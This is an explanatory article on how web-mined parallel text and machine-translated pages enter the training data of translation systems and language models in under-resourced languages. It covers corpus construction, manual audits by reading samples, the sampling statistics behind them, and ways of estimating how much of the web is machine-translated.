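# How scraped translations and multilingual web text distort the values of language models in under-resourced languages

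## How scraped translations reach language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and most of the text it learns from comes from the public web. Far more of that text is in English than in any other language. An under-resourced language is one with little usable digital text relative to English. Swahili and Khmer are both under-resourced, though each has millions of speakers. In such languages, a good part of the text that crawlers collect is translated, much of it by software. Some of the collected text is labeled as the wrong language, and some is paired with a foreign sentence that it does not translate.

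Both machine translation (MT) systems and language models learn from this material. MT systems need bitext (also called parallel text), which consists of pairs of sentences or documents in two languages that are supposed to be translations of each other. Language models mainly need ordinary text in one language at a time, though some developers add bitext as well. People publish MT output on the web, and crawlers later collect it for language models. A fault in the bitext can therefore reach a language model even if its developers never used bitext.

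### Mining bitext from a crawl

Older collections of bitext come from bodies such as the European Parliament and the United Nations, which employ professional translators. The translations are good, but they are formal, mostly political, and cover few languages. The alternative is a web-mined corpus, which software builds by searching a crawl for sentences that are translations of each other.

*CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure on a very large scale. The researchers began with ten snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that crawls the web every month. They removed repeated paragraphs, which can make up 70 percent of a raw crawl, and used language identification software to sort the documents by language. They then dropped documents to which a language model trained on Wikipedia gave a low probability. Finally, they split the remaining documents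 into sentences and checked the language of each sentence, which left 32.7 billion different sentences in 38 languages.

An encoder called LASER then turns every sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, its embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings whatever their language, so comparing embeddings can find new translations. El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues note in *CCAligned* (2019) that LASER learned to do this from earlier bitext, including parliamentary records, film subtitles and volunteer translations.

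Next, a program runs a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the *k* sentences in the other language whose embeddings are closest to each sentence's own. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Japanese and Russian have about 3 billion sentences each, so searching that pair alone requires about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ comparisons.

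The obvious last step would be to accept every pair above some fixed cosine. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, showed why this works badly: some sentences are fairly close to a great many others, so a wrong pair can have a higher cosine than a right one. They proposed a margin score, which divides the cosine of a pair by the average cosine between each side and its own nearest neighbours:

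$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_x+A_y)}$$

Here $A_x$ is the average cosine between x and its *k* nearest neighbours in the other language, and $A_y$ is the same average for y. A score near 1 means that x and y are no closer to each other than they are, on average, to their nearest neighbours.

Two of their French sentences illustrate the method with *k* = 4. The first lists farm products, namely tea, rice, sugar, tobacco, camphor, fruit and silk. Its four nearest English sentences are about other crops, and none is a translation. Their cosines are 0.818, 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, which average 0.814. The second French sentence means that, as things stand, certain things can safely be ignored. Its nearest English sentence is a correct translation with a cosine of 0.737, and the next three have cosines of 0.499, 0.498 and 0.488, so the average is 0.556. Any fixed cosine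 threshold low enough to accept the correct pair also accepts the wrong one. The ratio method instead divides a pair's cosine by the average for its neighbours. If we assume for simplicity that the English sentences have French neighbours with the same average similarity, the wrong pair scores 0.818 / 0.814 = 1.00 and the correct pair scores 0.737 / 0.556 = 1.33, so a threshold of 1.06 separates them. On a standard English–German test, switching from plain cosine to this ratio raised F1, which combines the share of found pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are found, from 77.0 to 94.8.

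The denominator also depends on how much text a language has. Suppose the first sentence were in a language with so few sentences that the English crop sentence had only poor neighbours there, with an average similarity of 0.70. The same wrong pair would then score 0.818 / 0.757 = 1.08 and pass. The 0.70 is invented and doesn't show how often this happens, but the formula gives a reason to expect more false pairs where text is scarce. CCMatrix avoids this problem for pairs with English because Schwenk and colleagues averaged over the English neighbours alone, as searching for neighbours of 8.7 billion English sentences would have taken too much computation.

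They also raised *k* from 4 to 16, because in a corpus of billions of sentences the four nearest may all be good translations, which would push the score of a correct pair down to 1. To choose the threshold, they trained Hungarian–Danish translation systems at several settings. A threshold of 1.06 gave the best BLEU score, which measures how much the wording of a system's output overlaps with a human translation. They then used that value for all 38 languages and obtained 4.5 billion pairs, 661 million of them with English. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later release holds 10.9 billion pairs in 90 languages.

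CCMatrix compares every sentence with every other, a method called global mining. Local mining first finds corresponding pages, then aligns sentences only within them. El-Kishky and colleagues paired pages whose web addresses were identical once the language code was removed, such as aaa.com/b/en and aaa.com/b/vi, because such pages are probably versions of each other. This rule produced 392 million page pairs from 169 billion crawled documents. It works only if site owners put a real translation at the matching address, and it doesn't show whether a person or a program made the translation.

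### The corpora

Seven collections appear below. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) describes how five of them were made. The other two are CCMatrix and FineWeb-2, and *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the latter. Several models recur in the last column. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) introduces M2M-100, a 100-language translation system. EuroLLM is a family of open language models covering the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and its latest report is *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). *Apertus* (2025) presents an open Swiss language model whose training data spans 1,811 languages. Google's mT5 is an older multilingual language model.

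| Corpus | Content | How its makers built it | What has trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Bitext | Matching web addresses in 68 Common Crawl snapshots, then sentence alignment with LASER | M2M-100, EuroLLM |
| CCMatrix | Bitext | Margin score over all sentences in ten snapshots (first version) | M2M-100, EuroLLM |
| WikiMatrix | Bitext | Margin score over Wikipedia: 135 million pairs in 1,620 language pairs | Translation models for 45 languages, EuroLLM |
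| ParaCrawl | Bitext | Selected websites, mainly in European languages; alignment of pages, then of sentences, then a noise filter | Translation systems for several European languages, EuroLLM |
| OSCAR | Single-language text | One snapshot from November 2018, with language identification line by line and removal of duplicates | Language models for Arabic, Bengali, Tamil and many others |
| mC4 | Single-language text | 71 snapshots, 101 languages, with filters for very short pages and for "bad words" | mT5, EuroLLM |
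| FineWeb-2 | Single-language text | 96 snapshots from 2013 to 2024, 1,868 combinations of language and script, with filter settings adapted to each | Apertus |

The makers of these corpora tested most of them indirectly, by training models on them and scoring the results, mostly in well-resourced languages. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that CCAligned's sentence pairs were tested on Danish, Croatian, Slovenian, Slovak, Lithuanian and Estonian. When they read samples from less tested languages, they found far worse text.

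### Four routes from the web to a model

Scraped translations reach models most directly when a translation system is trained on bitext. M2M-100 learned from 7.5 billion sentence pairs mined from CCMatrix, CCAligned and their extensions. Where the system was still weak, Fan and colleagues used it to make more training data through backtranslation, in which the system translates genuine target-language sentences into the source language and the results become the source side of new training pairs. They chose 100 directions in which the system scored only between 2 and 10 BLEU, which is very poor, and marked the new pairs as synthetic. Adding them almost always raised the score. Mining tools can also be trained on mined text. For some languages, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's 200-language translation project, trained new sentence encoders on CCMatrix bitext and then used them to mine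 more. For Tamashek, a Berber language, there was too little text to mine any bitext of good quality.

Translations also reach language models by a second route, as published web pages. Free machine translation has been online since late 1997, about as long as researchers have scraped the web for bitext. Thompson and colleagues traced some of the translations now online to low-quality English articles, on topics like being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners, which somebody apparently translated into many languages at once to earn advertising revenue. Machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in some under-resourced languages. Because they have accumulated over many years, many were produced by systems considerably worse than today's.

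Those pages then enter pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from raw text. This third route is probably the hardest to see. A page machine-translated into Swahili enters the data as a Swahili page. FineWeb-2's filters check features such as common words, repetition and line endings, and a fluent machine translation passes these checks. Complete pairs of sentences and their translations seem to enter by accident much less often. *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a study of parallel data in pretraining, ran language detection over an English-centred training set and found very little stray parallel text.

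Finally, some developers put bitext into pretraining on purpose, hoping that a model will connect its languages better and translate better. The amount varies widely. To set it for the first EuroLLM model, Martins, Fernandes and colleagues (*EuroLLM*, 2024) trained small models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with parallel data making up 0, 25 or 37.5 percent of the data in each language other than English. Adding bitext did not make the models worse at predicting web pages and Wikipedia, and it made them much better at predicting parallel text, though going from 25 to 37.5 percent helped little. They settled on 20 percent for each language. For the larger model in *EuroLLM-9B*, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) kept this mix for nearly all of the 4 trillion training tokens and cut parallel data to 2 percent for roughly the last 40 billion. Both recent EuroLLM reports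 list all four bitext corpora in the table among their sources, filtered for translation quality. Apertus adds parallel data in its fifth pretraining stage, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a report on a model for Southeast Asian languages.

Other recent figures come from experiments and from models built for translation. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports that 65 million English–Finnish pairs were available, about 4.5 billion tokens, for a training run of 200 billion. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes data mixes for continued pretraining, the further training of an existing language model on more raw text. One mix contains about 1.1 billion tokens per language. Parallel text makes up 91 percent of these for Danish, 43 percent for Kazakh and 6.5 percent for Khmer, apparently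 because the parallel text ran out and ordinary text made up the difference. If that pattern is common, models are directly given relatively little parallel text in the languages with the least text, and the quality of ordinary web pages in those languages matters all the more.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, where they trained models on English educational web pages and machine translations of those pages, with about 150 billion tokens available in Swahili. The Swahili half of the training text was therefore entirely machine-translated, and English-speaking authors had chosen every topic in it. Some ways of arranging the data beat others on the study's reading and reasoning tests, but those tests do not measure what a model approves of in Swahili.

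Machine translation also affects how developers select human-written text. The EuroLLM developers needed a classifier to grade web pages for educational value in every language. They only had graded pages in English, so they machine-translated those pages and trained the classifier on the translations. They then used it to grade non-English web pages, and for the 22-billion-parameter model, they used the grades to decide which pages to include in each phase of training.

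### What counts as a value distortion

Value distortion occurs when the judgements a model expresses or applies in a language shift away from a stated reference. A model expresses a judgement when, for example, it answers that grown children should let their parents choose a spouse. It applies a judgement when it moderates a forum and deletes a comment on the subject after marking it as disrespectful.

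The definition needs a reference because the same answers can count as distorted in opposite directions, depending on what they are compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a hundred versions of the marriage question in some language and sides with the parents 40 times. In English it does so 20 times, and in a survey 70 percent of the language's speakers side with the parents. The model then favours parental authority more than it does in English but less than the speakers do. Measuring the effect of the scraped translations requires a third reference, the same model trained without them. If that model sided with the parents 55 times, the translations moved 15 answers away from the speakers' view. Nobody can check a claim of distortion that names no reference, and two people who seem to disagree about one may be using different references.

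Text-quality scores cannot replace any of these. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and reading or knowledge tests measure whether a model answers correctly. Penedo and colleagues, who chose the filters for FineWeb-2 using 84 such tests, state that the tests do not measure bias or diversity. A corpus can improve on all of these scores whether or not the judgements of a model trained on it change.

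### Random and systematic error

Most errors in scraped text probably don't distort a model's values, because they favor no particular view. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about daughters who turn down a suitor, half of them approving and half disapproving, and a translation system reverses the verdict in one sentence out of ten at random. About 500 sentences flip in each direction, so the text remains evenly divided, typically to within 0.3 percentage points. With a million sentences, the typical gap shrinks to 0.03 points, because random errors average out as the amount of data grows.

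If the system instead reverses one in ten approving sentences and no disapproving ones, approval falls to 45 percent. Such reversals might happen because the target language's most common word for "strong-willed" is an insult when applied to a girl. Using a million sentences would only make the 45 percent figure more precise. Systematic errors all push in the same direction, so more data of the same kind teaches a model the bias more firmly. This system makes fewer errors than the random one (500 against 1,000), so ranking the two by error count would wrongly favor it.

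The random reversals cancelled out because opinion in the text was evenly divided. If 80 percent of the sentences had been approving, the same errors would have reduced that share to 74 percent, and more data would not have corrected the difference. Random errors can therefore make a community with a firm view look undecided. It is worth checking whether the errors shift the overall balance of opinion, as well as whether individual mistakes favor one side.

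Scraped text can become biased in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. The first is through misaligned pairs, whose two sides are in the right languages but differ in meaning, so a translation system trained on them learns false equivalences. WikiMatrix, for example, has many pairs that are similar in structure but state different facts. Random mismatches have little effect on a model's values, but regularly pairing a word for one religion with a word for another can distort them. In single-language text, each sentence stands alone, so misalignment matters only when the text includes output from translation systems that learned from the bad pairs.

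Even when the two sides belong together, the translation may alter the text by turning a neutral word into a harsh one or a request into an order. The insult in the example above is one such change. A reader who sees only the translated page has no way to notice, because the page may be fluent.

The sources may also be unrepresentative, even if every sentence is correct and every translation faithful. For example, from a translated list of six tips for new boat owners, a model can learn that people who write in the language care about owning boats, even when most of its speakers live far from any marina. Text originally written in the language can be unrepresentative too. In 1,320 of the 1,868 language–script combinations in FineWeb-2, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

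## Auditing a corpus by reading a sample

The most direct way to find out what a web-mined corpus contains is to read a random sample of its lines. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for five of the corpora in the table above, and several later auditors have adapted their procedure. They checked whether each line was usable text in the right language, but didn't record the values it expressed. An audit of those values will need the same kind of sample and will have the same problems with it.

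### The procedure

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology community, who between them could read about 70 languages well. They drew 100 random lines per language from each corpus, or took every line if there were fewer. Lines ranged from one word to a short paragraph. They took at least the ten smallest languages in each corpus and added others for which they had found speakers, so the languages weren't a random sample.

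One rater gave each line, or each pair of lines in bitext, one of six codes:

| Code | Meaning | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CC | Correct translation, natural text of about five words or more | A line about turning a swimming pool into a pond, in English and German |
| CS | Correct, but only a word or short phrase | "movies, dad" with its Italian equivalent |
| CB | Correct, but boilerplate | A reference number in English and Lingala |
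| X | Right languages, wrong translation | An English sentence naming the British prime minister, paired with a Dutch one naming the Dutch prime minister |
| WL | At least one side is in the wrong language | A supposedly Zaza sentence that is in Irish |
| NL | At least one side is not language | "organic peanut butter" paired with a row of black squares |

For single-language text, the raters did not use code X. They also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. The rules were lenient because the aim was an upper bound on quality, so a translation with mistakes passed if it conveyed most of the meaning. A native speaker could rate 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a rater working in an unfamiliar language could need two hours.

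### The results of 2021

The volunteers rated 205 language samples. Fewer than half of the lines were usable in 87 of them, and 15 had no usable lines. "Correct" in the next table combines CC, CS and CB.

| Corpus | Languages read | Correct, languages weighted equally | Correct, sentences weighted equally | Most common fault, languages weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | Not language, 31% |
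| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | Wrong translation, 68% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | Wrong translation, 19% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | Wrong language, 16% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | Not language, 7% |

The languages differ from row to row, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the corpora. Within each corpus, the smaller languages tended to have worse text. In 11 CCAligned languages, more than 10 percent of the lines were pornographic, and in Oromo 24 percent were. A translation system trained on many such lines containing the Oromo word for "girl" could learn to associate the word with sex, though the audit didn't test for this.

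The difference between the two columns of averages helps to explain why nobody had noticed the errors in languages with little text. CCAligned has 98.4 million sentence pairs for Spanish, 58 percent of them correct in the sample, and 21,562 for Lingala, 8 percent of them correct. The average is 33 percent if both languages count equally, but 58 percent if every pair does, because Spanish has more than 4,500 times as many pairs. In mC4, more than 63 percent of lines come from the eight largest languages, all of which are nearly flawless.

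To answer a question about one language, the auditor should look at that language's own sample, since neither average is much use. The sentence-weighted average probably overstates the quality of the text a multilingual model is trained on, because some developers repeat the text of small languages during training. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), for example, set a limit of ten passes through any one language's data.

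### Text under the wrong language label

For someone studying values, a wrong label may do more harm than garbage, since it attributes one community's text to another. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the text mC4 labels as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, is Kinyarwanda, spoken mostly in Rwanda and Uganda. Much of its Hawaiian is Twi, from Ghana. A researcher trying to explain a model's answers in Hawaiian could search Hawaiian websites for a long time without finding the cause.

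Some labels are wrong because corpus makers use nonstandard or incorrect language codes. The same audit found 83 such codes, 70 of them in JW300, a collection of bitext from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Of JW300's 417 language codes, 48 stand for sign languages, but the text under them is in a widely used written language, usually English or Spanish. The "Zambian Sign Language" data consists of English sentences paired with copies of themselves, probably because the pages carried videos with sign-language interpretation. Twelve other codes begin with "jw", an old code for Javanese, but belong to languages such as Damara Khoekhoe and Digor Ossetian. In OSCAR, the data under the code for Tosk Albanian is in Alemannic, a group of German dialects.

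Language tools are affected too. *AfroScope* (2026), which presents a framework for studying Africa's languages, cites an earlier finding that many of fastText's pretrained word embeddings were full of words from other languages. An auditor should therefore have a speaker confirm the sample's language before attributing any opinion in it to the people who speak that language.

### What 100 lines can establish

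Suppose that none of 100 random lines is correct. If a share *p* of the whole corpus were correct, the chance of drawing no correct line would be

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

which drops below 5 percent once *p* passes 2.95 percent. The sample therefore supports the claim that less than about 3 percent of the text is correct. (For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of lines is a good approximation.) CCAligned's Fula sample had no correct pair, but the corpus has 73,022 Fula pairs, which leaves room for some 2,150 good ones.

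If 50 of 100 sampled lines are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 40 to 60 percent. Some of the 87 samples with fewer than half their lines correct may therefore come from data that is slightly more than half usable. Reading 400 lines halves the margin of error to five points.

Rare problems need larger samples. If a problem affects 1 percent of the lines, the chance that it never turns up in 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, one needs

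$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

which means 299 lines. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500.

Value audits mostly concern rare lines. Suppose that 1 percent of the lines in a corpus contain a judgement on whether parents should choose a spouse, and that an auditor wants to tell an even split of opinion from a 60–40 split. For a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs about 194 lines with such a judgement, which means reading about 19,400 random lines. Searching for words such as "bride", "suitor" and "elope" and reading a random sample of the hits takes far less work. The result then applies only to text that uses those words, and the auditor should say so.

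These formulas assume independent draws from the text the model was trained on. Developers often rank bitext by similarity score and train on the best part. *Quality Does Matter* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues) ranked web-mined corpora for English, Sinhala and Tamil this way and found large differences in quality between portions of the same corpus. A sample from the whole corpus can therefore mislead someone whose model was trained only on the top-ranked part. That part also contains bad pairs. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva, 2025) had professional translators judge pairs from the 100,000 ranked highest. The judged pairs included half-translated sentences and strings of cable sizes copied from one side to the other.

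An auditor who counts documents should also weight them by length, because a model learns from words. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) audited the Slovak part of FineWeb-2 by letting a language model explore it for suspicious groups of documents, which a native speaker then checked. The largest group was a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages, with 1.4 million documents. It makes up 5.3 percent of the documents but, because its pages are long, 12.3 percent of the words.

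### How much readers agree

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether raters need to know the language by having non-speakers re-rate some of the lines that speakers had rated. On OSCAR, the two groups agreed on 98 percent of the lines. On CCAligned, they agreed on 79 percent when choosing only between usable and unusable, and on 66 percent when using all six codes. A plain average over the ten languages listed gives only 54 percent for the six codes. The researchers concluded that good annotations don't require proficiency in the language.

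That conclusion is sound for finding ruined data, but the 79 percent is less impressive beside the 67 percent that a rater would have scored across the ten languages by always giving the more common verdict for each language. Only 5 percent of the Javanese pairs were correct, so a rater who rejected every pair unread would have agreed with the speaker 95 percent of the time, while the actual non-speaker agreed 92 percent of the time.

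Non-speakers relied on clues that have little to do with meaning, such as the wrong script or numbers that differed between the two sides of a sentence pair. They also searched the web for the sentence to see what page it came from. These checks can't show whether a word for an unmarried woman is neutral or insulting. A non-speaker can remove unusable text before a value audit, but shouldn't do more than that.

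Speakers also disagree with one another. For *Quality Beyond A Glance*, van Noord, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2025) hired two professional annotators for each of 11 languages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The highest kappa for any language was 0.71, but Maltese and Montenegrin were barely above 0.2. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports that one Czech annotator marked 34 percent of texts as unnatural and another marked 1 percent. If readers can differ that much about whether a page sounds natural, one reader can hardly settle whether it is disrespectful. At least two speakers should judge each line separately, and the auditor should publish their disagreements, since people who share a language may well differ in their values.

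### Whether newer corpora are better

Web corpora for larger languages are mostly clean, at least of the faults that readers have looked for. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes the second release from HPLT, a European project that builds web corpora for almost 200 languages. Readers of 22 languages inspected 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls. Pornography and wrong-language text each made up around 0 to 3 percent in most languages. About 10 percent of the texts seemed unnatural, and the rate of unnatural text in the newer Common Crawl snapshots was roughly half that in the other groups.

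For the third release, Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages read an average of 348 documents each. The 95 percent interval for the share of Yoruba documents in the wrong language was 4 to 11 percent. In the 2021 audit, 14 percent of mC4's Yoruba lines were in the wrong language, but the sample was so small that the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent. Yoruba has probably improved, though the intervals overlap and the 2021 audit counted lines rather than documents. Between 66 and 75 percent of Bosnian documents are still in another language, mostly Serbian.

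Careful cleaning seems to explain more of a corpus's quality than its date does. MaCoCu, a collection of bitext for European languages, has two versions built from the same crawled pages, but the second used better software to identify languages and pair documents. van Noord and colleagues had annotators read 200 pairs per corpus and language, and the second version scored clearly higher than the first. Overall, 64 percent of MaCoCu's pairs were acceptable translations, compared with 31 percent of CCMatrix's.

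Small languages have gained much less. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, most of whom also speak Italian. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker applied the 2021 codes to 100 lines from each Lombard corpus. Among the single-language corpora, 45 percent of the sampled lines were usable in Glot500 and 12 percent in HPLT 3.0. Most of the other HPLT lines were in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. NLLB, a bitext corpus, has 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, but only one of the 100 sampled was usable. The 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 5.4 percent, or about 15,000 to 475,000 usable pairs.

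Signoroni and Rychlý rated 7 percent of the sample from CulturaX, another single-language corpus, as usable. The other 93 percent was boilerplate, which they did not count as usable, and almost all of it came from bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and railway stations. The same sample would have scored 100 percent under the combined "correct" category of 2021, so comparing two audits requires checking what each counted as a good line.

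Some newer corpora look better partly because their makers removed the worst languages. For MADLAD-400, a web corpus from Google, two researchers read 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they couldn't speak. They dropped 79 languages and renamed or merged five datasets labeled with the wrong language. This was a sensible way to catch severe problems, but a fault found in one document out of ten still has a 12 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 20.

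African languages remain scarce even in larger corpora. They account for less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb-2, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

Cleaner text also doesn't always make a measurable difference to a model. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) compares four corpora in 11 European languages and finds clear differences in quality, but no significant effect on the language models trained on them. Its test tasks, too, were not about values. Translation systems, however, do tend to be better where the 2021 audit found more correct pairs.

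### What these codes miss

Kreutzer and colleagues noted that they had not estimated how much text came from machine translation, bots or language models. They also wished they had included a code for text that is correct but unnatural.

The Slovak audit shows that reading a sample can miss probable machine translation. The language model flagged 73,835 pages on sites whose addresses begin with "slo.", mostly fluent articles about health and lifestyle. Many page addresses contained Russian words in Latin letters, which suggests that someone had machine-translated a set of Russian articles in bulk. The native speaker, who didn't see the addresses, marked only one of 14 sampled pages (7 percent) as defective, about the same as the 8 percent among documents drawn at random. The reader had followed the guidelines, which allowed "a decent translation" as good text and didn't require checking where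 a page came from. Most of these labels also date from before Šuppa and colleagues tightened their definition of junk. If Russian health advice reflects different assumptions about doctors, women or old age, this audit would not have found them.

The codes do not record a text's viewpoint. One of the 2021 examples of a correct short translation is an Aymara phrase about Halloween, which counts as good data even if few Aymara speakers in the Andes care about the holiday.

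Software can't yet make up for these gaps. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that score whether two sentences match and nine that score translation quality. None was reliable in every translation direction, and even a high score doesn't show whose opinion a sentence expresses.

### Extra columns for a value audit

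A value audit can keep the old codes as a first pass and then add columns for the lines that survive:

| Column | What goes in it | Who should fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Dialect, region or spelling system | A speaker who knows several varieties |
| Judgement | The person or act that the writer approves of, condemns or takes for granted; blank for most lines | Two or more speakers, separately |
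| Stance | Whether the writer shares the judgement or only reports it | The same speakers |
| Strength | For bitext, whether one side is harsher, warmer or more polite than the other | Two or more people fluent in both languages |
| Familiarity | Whether people the reader knows would say this, and in these words | Speakers of different ages, regions and religions |
| Origin | Native text, human translation, machine translation or unclear | A speaker first, then someone who can examine the page |
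| Publisher | The site and the institution behind it | Anyone with the web address |

In one invented pair, the English side says a woman decided to stay single, while the other side says, in a pitying tone, that she was left without a husband. A lenient rater would mark this pair correct. In the new columns, the pity goes under "judgement" and the difference between the two sides under "strength".

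An auditor can use the "strength" column to distinguish random from systematic error with few lines. Suppose that the two sides differ in harshness in 20 pairs, and the under-resourced language is harsher in 17 of them. If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000. This would be good evidence of a systematic error, though 20 pairs are far too few to measure its size.

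The "variety" column matters because good text can come from only some of a language's speakers. Signoroni and Rychlý found that even in professionally translated Lombard test sets, about 60 percent of the text follows Western spelling systems and only about 15 percent follows Eastern ones. Text in Eastern varieties is almost absent from the usable web data.

*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a news-translation project that is a good example of how to staff an audit. Everyone who worked on a language was a native speaker who knew the communities that use it, and each language had a coordinator who passed information between the translators and the quality checkers. The project produced new translations, but an audit of values needs the same knowledge of the language and its communities.

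Readers should fill in every column except "origin" before they see the web address, because knowing that a page comes from a mission or a ministry may lead them to read a condemnation into a neutral sentence. For "origin", the speaker's first guess often won't be enough, because the evidence of machine translation may be in the address or in copies of the same page in other languages.

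## Finding machine-translated pages

Thompson and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated. They counted how many languages each sentence appears in, rather than trying to recognise machine translation by its style, and then checked whether sentences found in many languages are worse translations than sentences found in only two. Counting requires no speaker of the language and no labelled examples, which makes it attractive for under-resourced languages. However, the count alone is not enough to establish whether a particular page was machine-translated.

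### Counting the languages of a sentence

CCMatrix stores sentences in pairs, so a sentence that exists in five languages can produce up to ten pairs. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups of mutual translations. Their program takes the pairs in order of margin score, highest first. If neither sentence in a pair belongs to a group yet, the pair starts a new one. If only one sentence belongs to a group, the other joins that group, and if both already belong to groups, the program skips the pair. It then keeps one sentence per language in each group, because the extra ones mostly differ in punctuation or capitalization. The number of languages in a group is the multi-way parallelism of every sentence in it.

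In an example with invented scores, the pair "hello"–"hola" scores 1.30 and starts a group. The pair "hello"–"olá" scores 1.25, and "olá" joins because "hello" is already in the group. The pair "hola"–"olá" scores 1.22 and changes nothing, since both are already in the group. The pair "Hello!"–"olá" scores 1.15 and adds "Hello!", but the clean-up removes it because the group already has an English sentence. The final group has one sentence each in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so its parallelism is 3.

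The count can be too low or too high. Groups never merge, so if "hello" were in one group and French "bonjour" and Italian "ciao" had started another, a later pair of "hello" and "bonjour" would not unite them, and both counts would be too low. The count can be too high when a word has more than one meaning. "Ciao" also means goodbye, so if it joined the group containing "hello", it could bring in French "au revoir", even though nobody had translated "hello" and "au revoir" into each other. This second error probably affects short sentences most, and the larger groups do contain shorter sentences.

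The 10.9 billion pairs contain 21.7 billion sentences, counting repeats. Merging reduced these to 7.9 billion different sentences, and the clean-up reduced them further to 6.4 billion, in 90 languages and 2.2 billion groups.

| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Length of English sentences (characters) | Translation quality score | "Conversation and opinion" | Religion |
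|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 104 | 74.5 | 22.5% | 3.4% |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 86 | 72.7 | 29.9% | 4.7% |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 71 | 70.4 | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 60 | 68.3 | 40.1% | 5.4% |

The quality score comes from CometQE, a model that scores translations without a human reference. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a million pairs in each of eight translation directions between large languages. The last two columns show shares of English sentences by topic.

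Groups of three or more languages hold 57.1 percent of the sentences in the table. These sentences all come from CCMatrix, which contains only sentences with at least one translation. Most sentences on the web have none that the miners found. In the crawls, 9.4 percent of the English sentences and 17.5 percent of the French ones had a translation. If English sentences were spread over the groups like the average, only about 5 percent of all English sentences would be in groups of three or more. The count also doesn't show whether people or machines translated them, so 57.1 percent is not the share of the web that is machine-translated.

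### From many languages to a machine

The main evidence that machines produced the translations in the large groups is that translation quality was 6.2 points lower in groups of eight or more languages than in groups of two. Quality fell in all eight translation directions, by 3.3 points for Japanese to English and 8.8 for Chinese to English, and the difference remained when the researchers compared sentences of similar length. Chained groups like the one with "au revoir" might explain some of the difference, but probably not such a regular decline.

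LASER, the encoder used to build CCMatrix, provides a second clue. When a sentence had both a human and a machine translation, LASER scored the machine translation as closer to the original, on average by about 2.8 points of cosine similarity (on a scale of 100). Highly parallel sentences also have higher margin scores, as one would expect if they were machine-translated. But this bias also complicates the estimate, because mining with LASER collects more machine translations, so their share of CCMatrix is probably higher than their share of all translations on the web.

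The most direct evidence for small languages comes from the ParaCrawl team. They told Thompson and colleagues that, in under-resourced languages supported by popular MT systems, simple rules for removing the output of common translation plug-ins filtered out most of the bitext they had scraped. These plug-ins translate websites automatically, so there is no need to infer from quality scores that their output is machine-translated. However, this was a personal communication and included no figures by language.

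The weakness of the quality test is that all eight translation directions run between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Average parallelism is 8.6 in the ten smallest languages and 4.0 in the ten largest, and Thompson and colleagues infer from this that machines made most of the translations in the smallest languages. Human translators could produce the same pattern. An organisation that pays someone to translate a leaflet into Khmer has probably already paid for French and Spanish, so the Khmer version ends up in a large group whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Jehovah's Witnesses publish in hundreds of languages, and a Bible verse can have far more than eight versions without machine translation. Parallelism also misses machine translation into a single language, such as the suspected translations of Russian health articles on the Slovak web.

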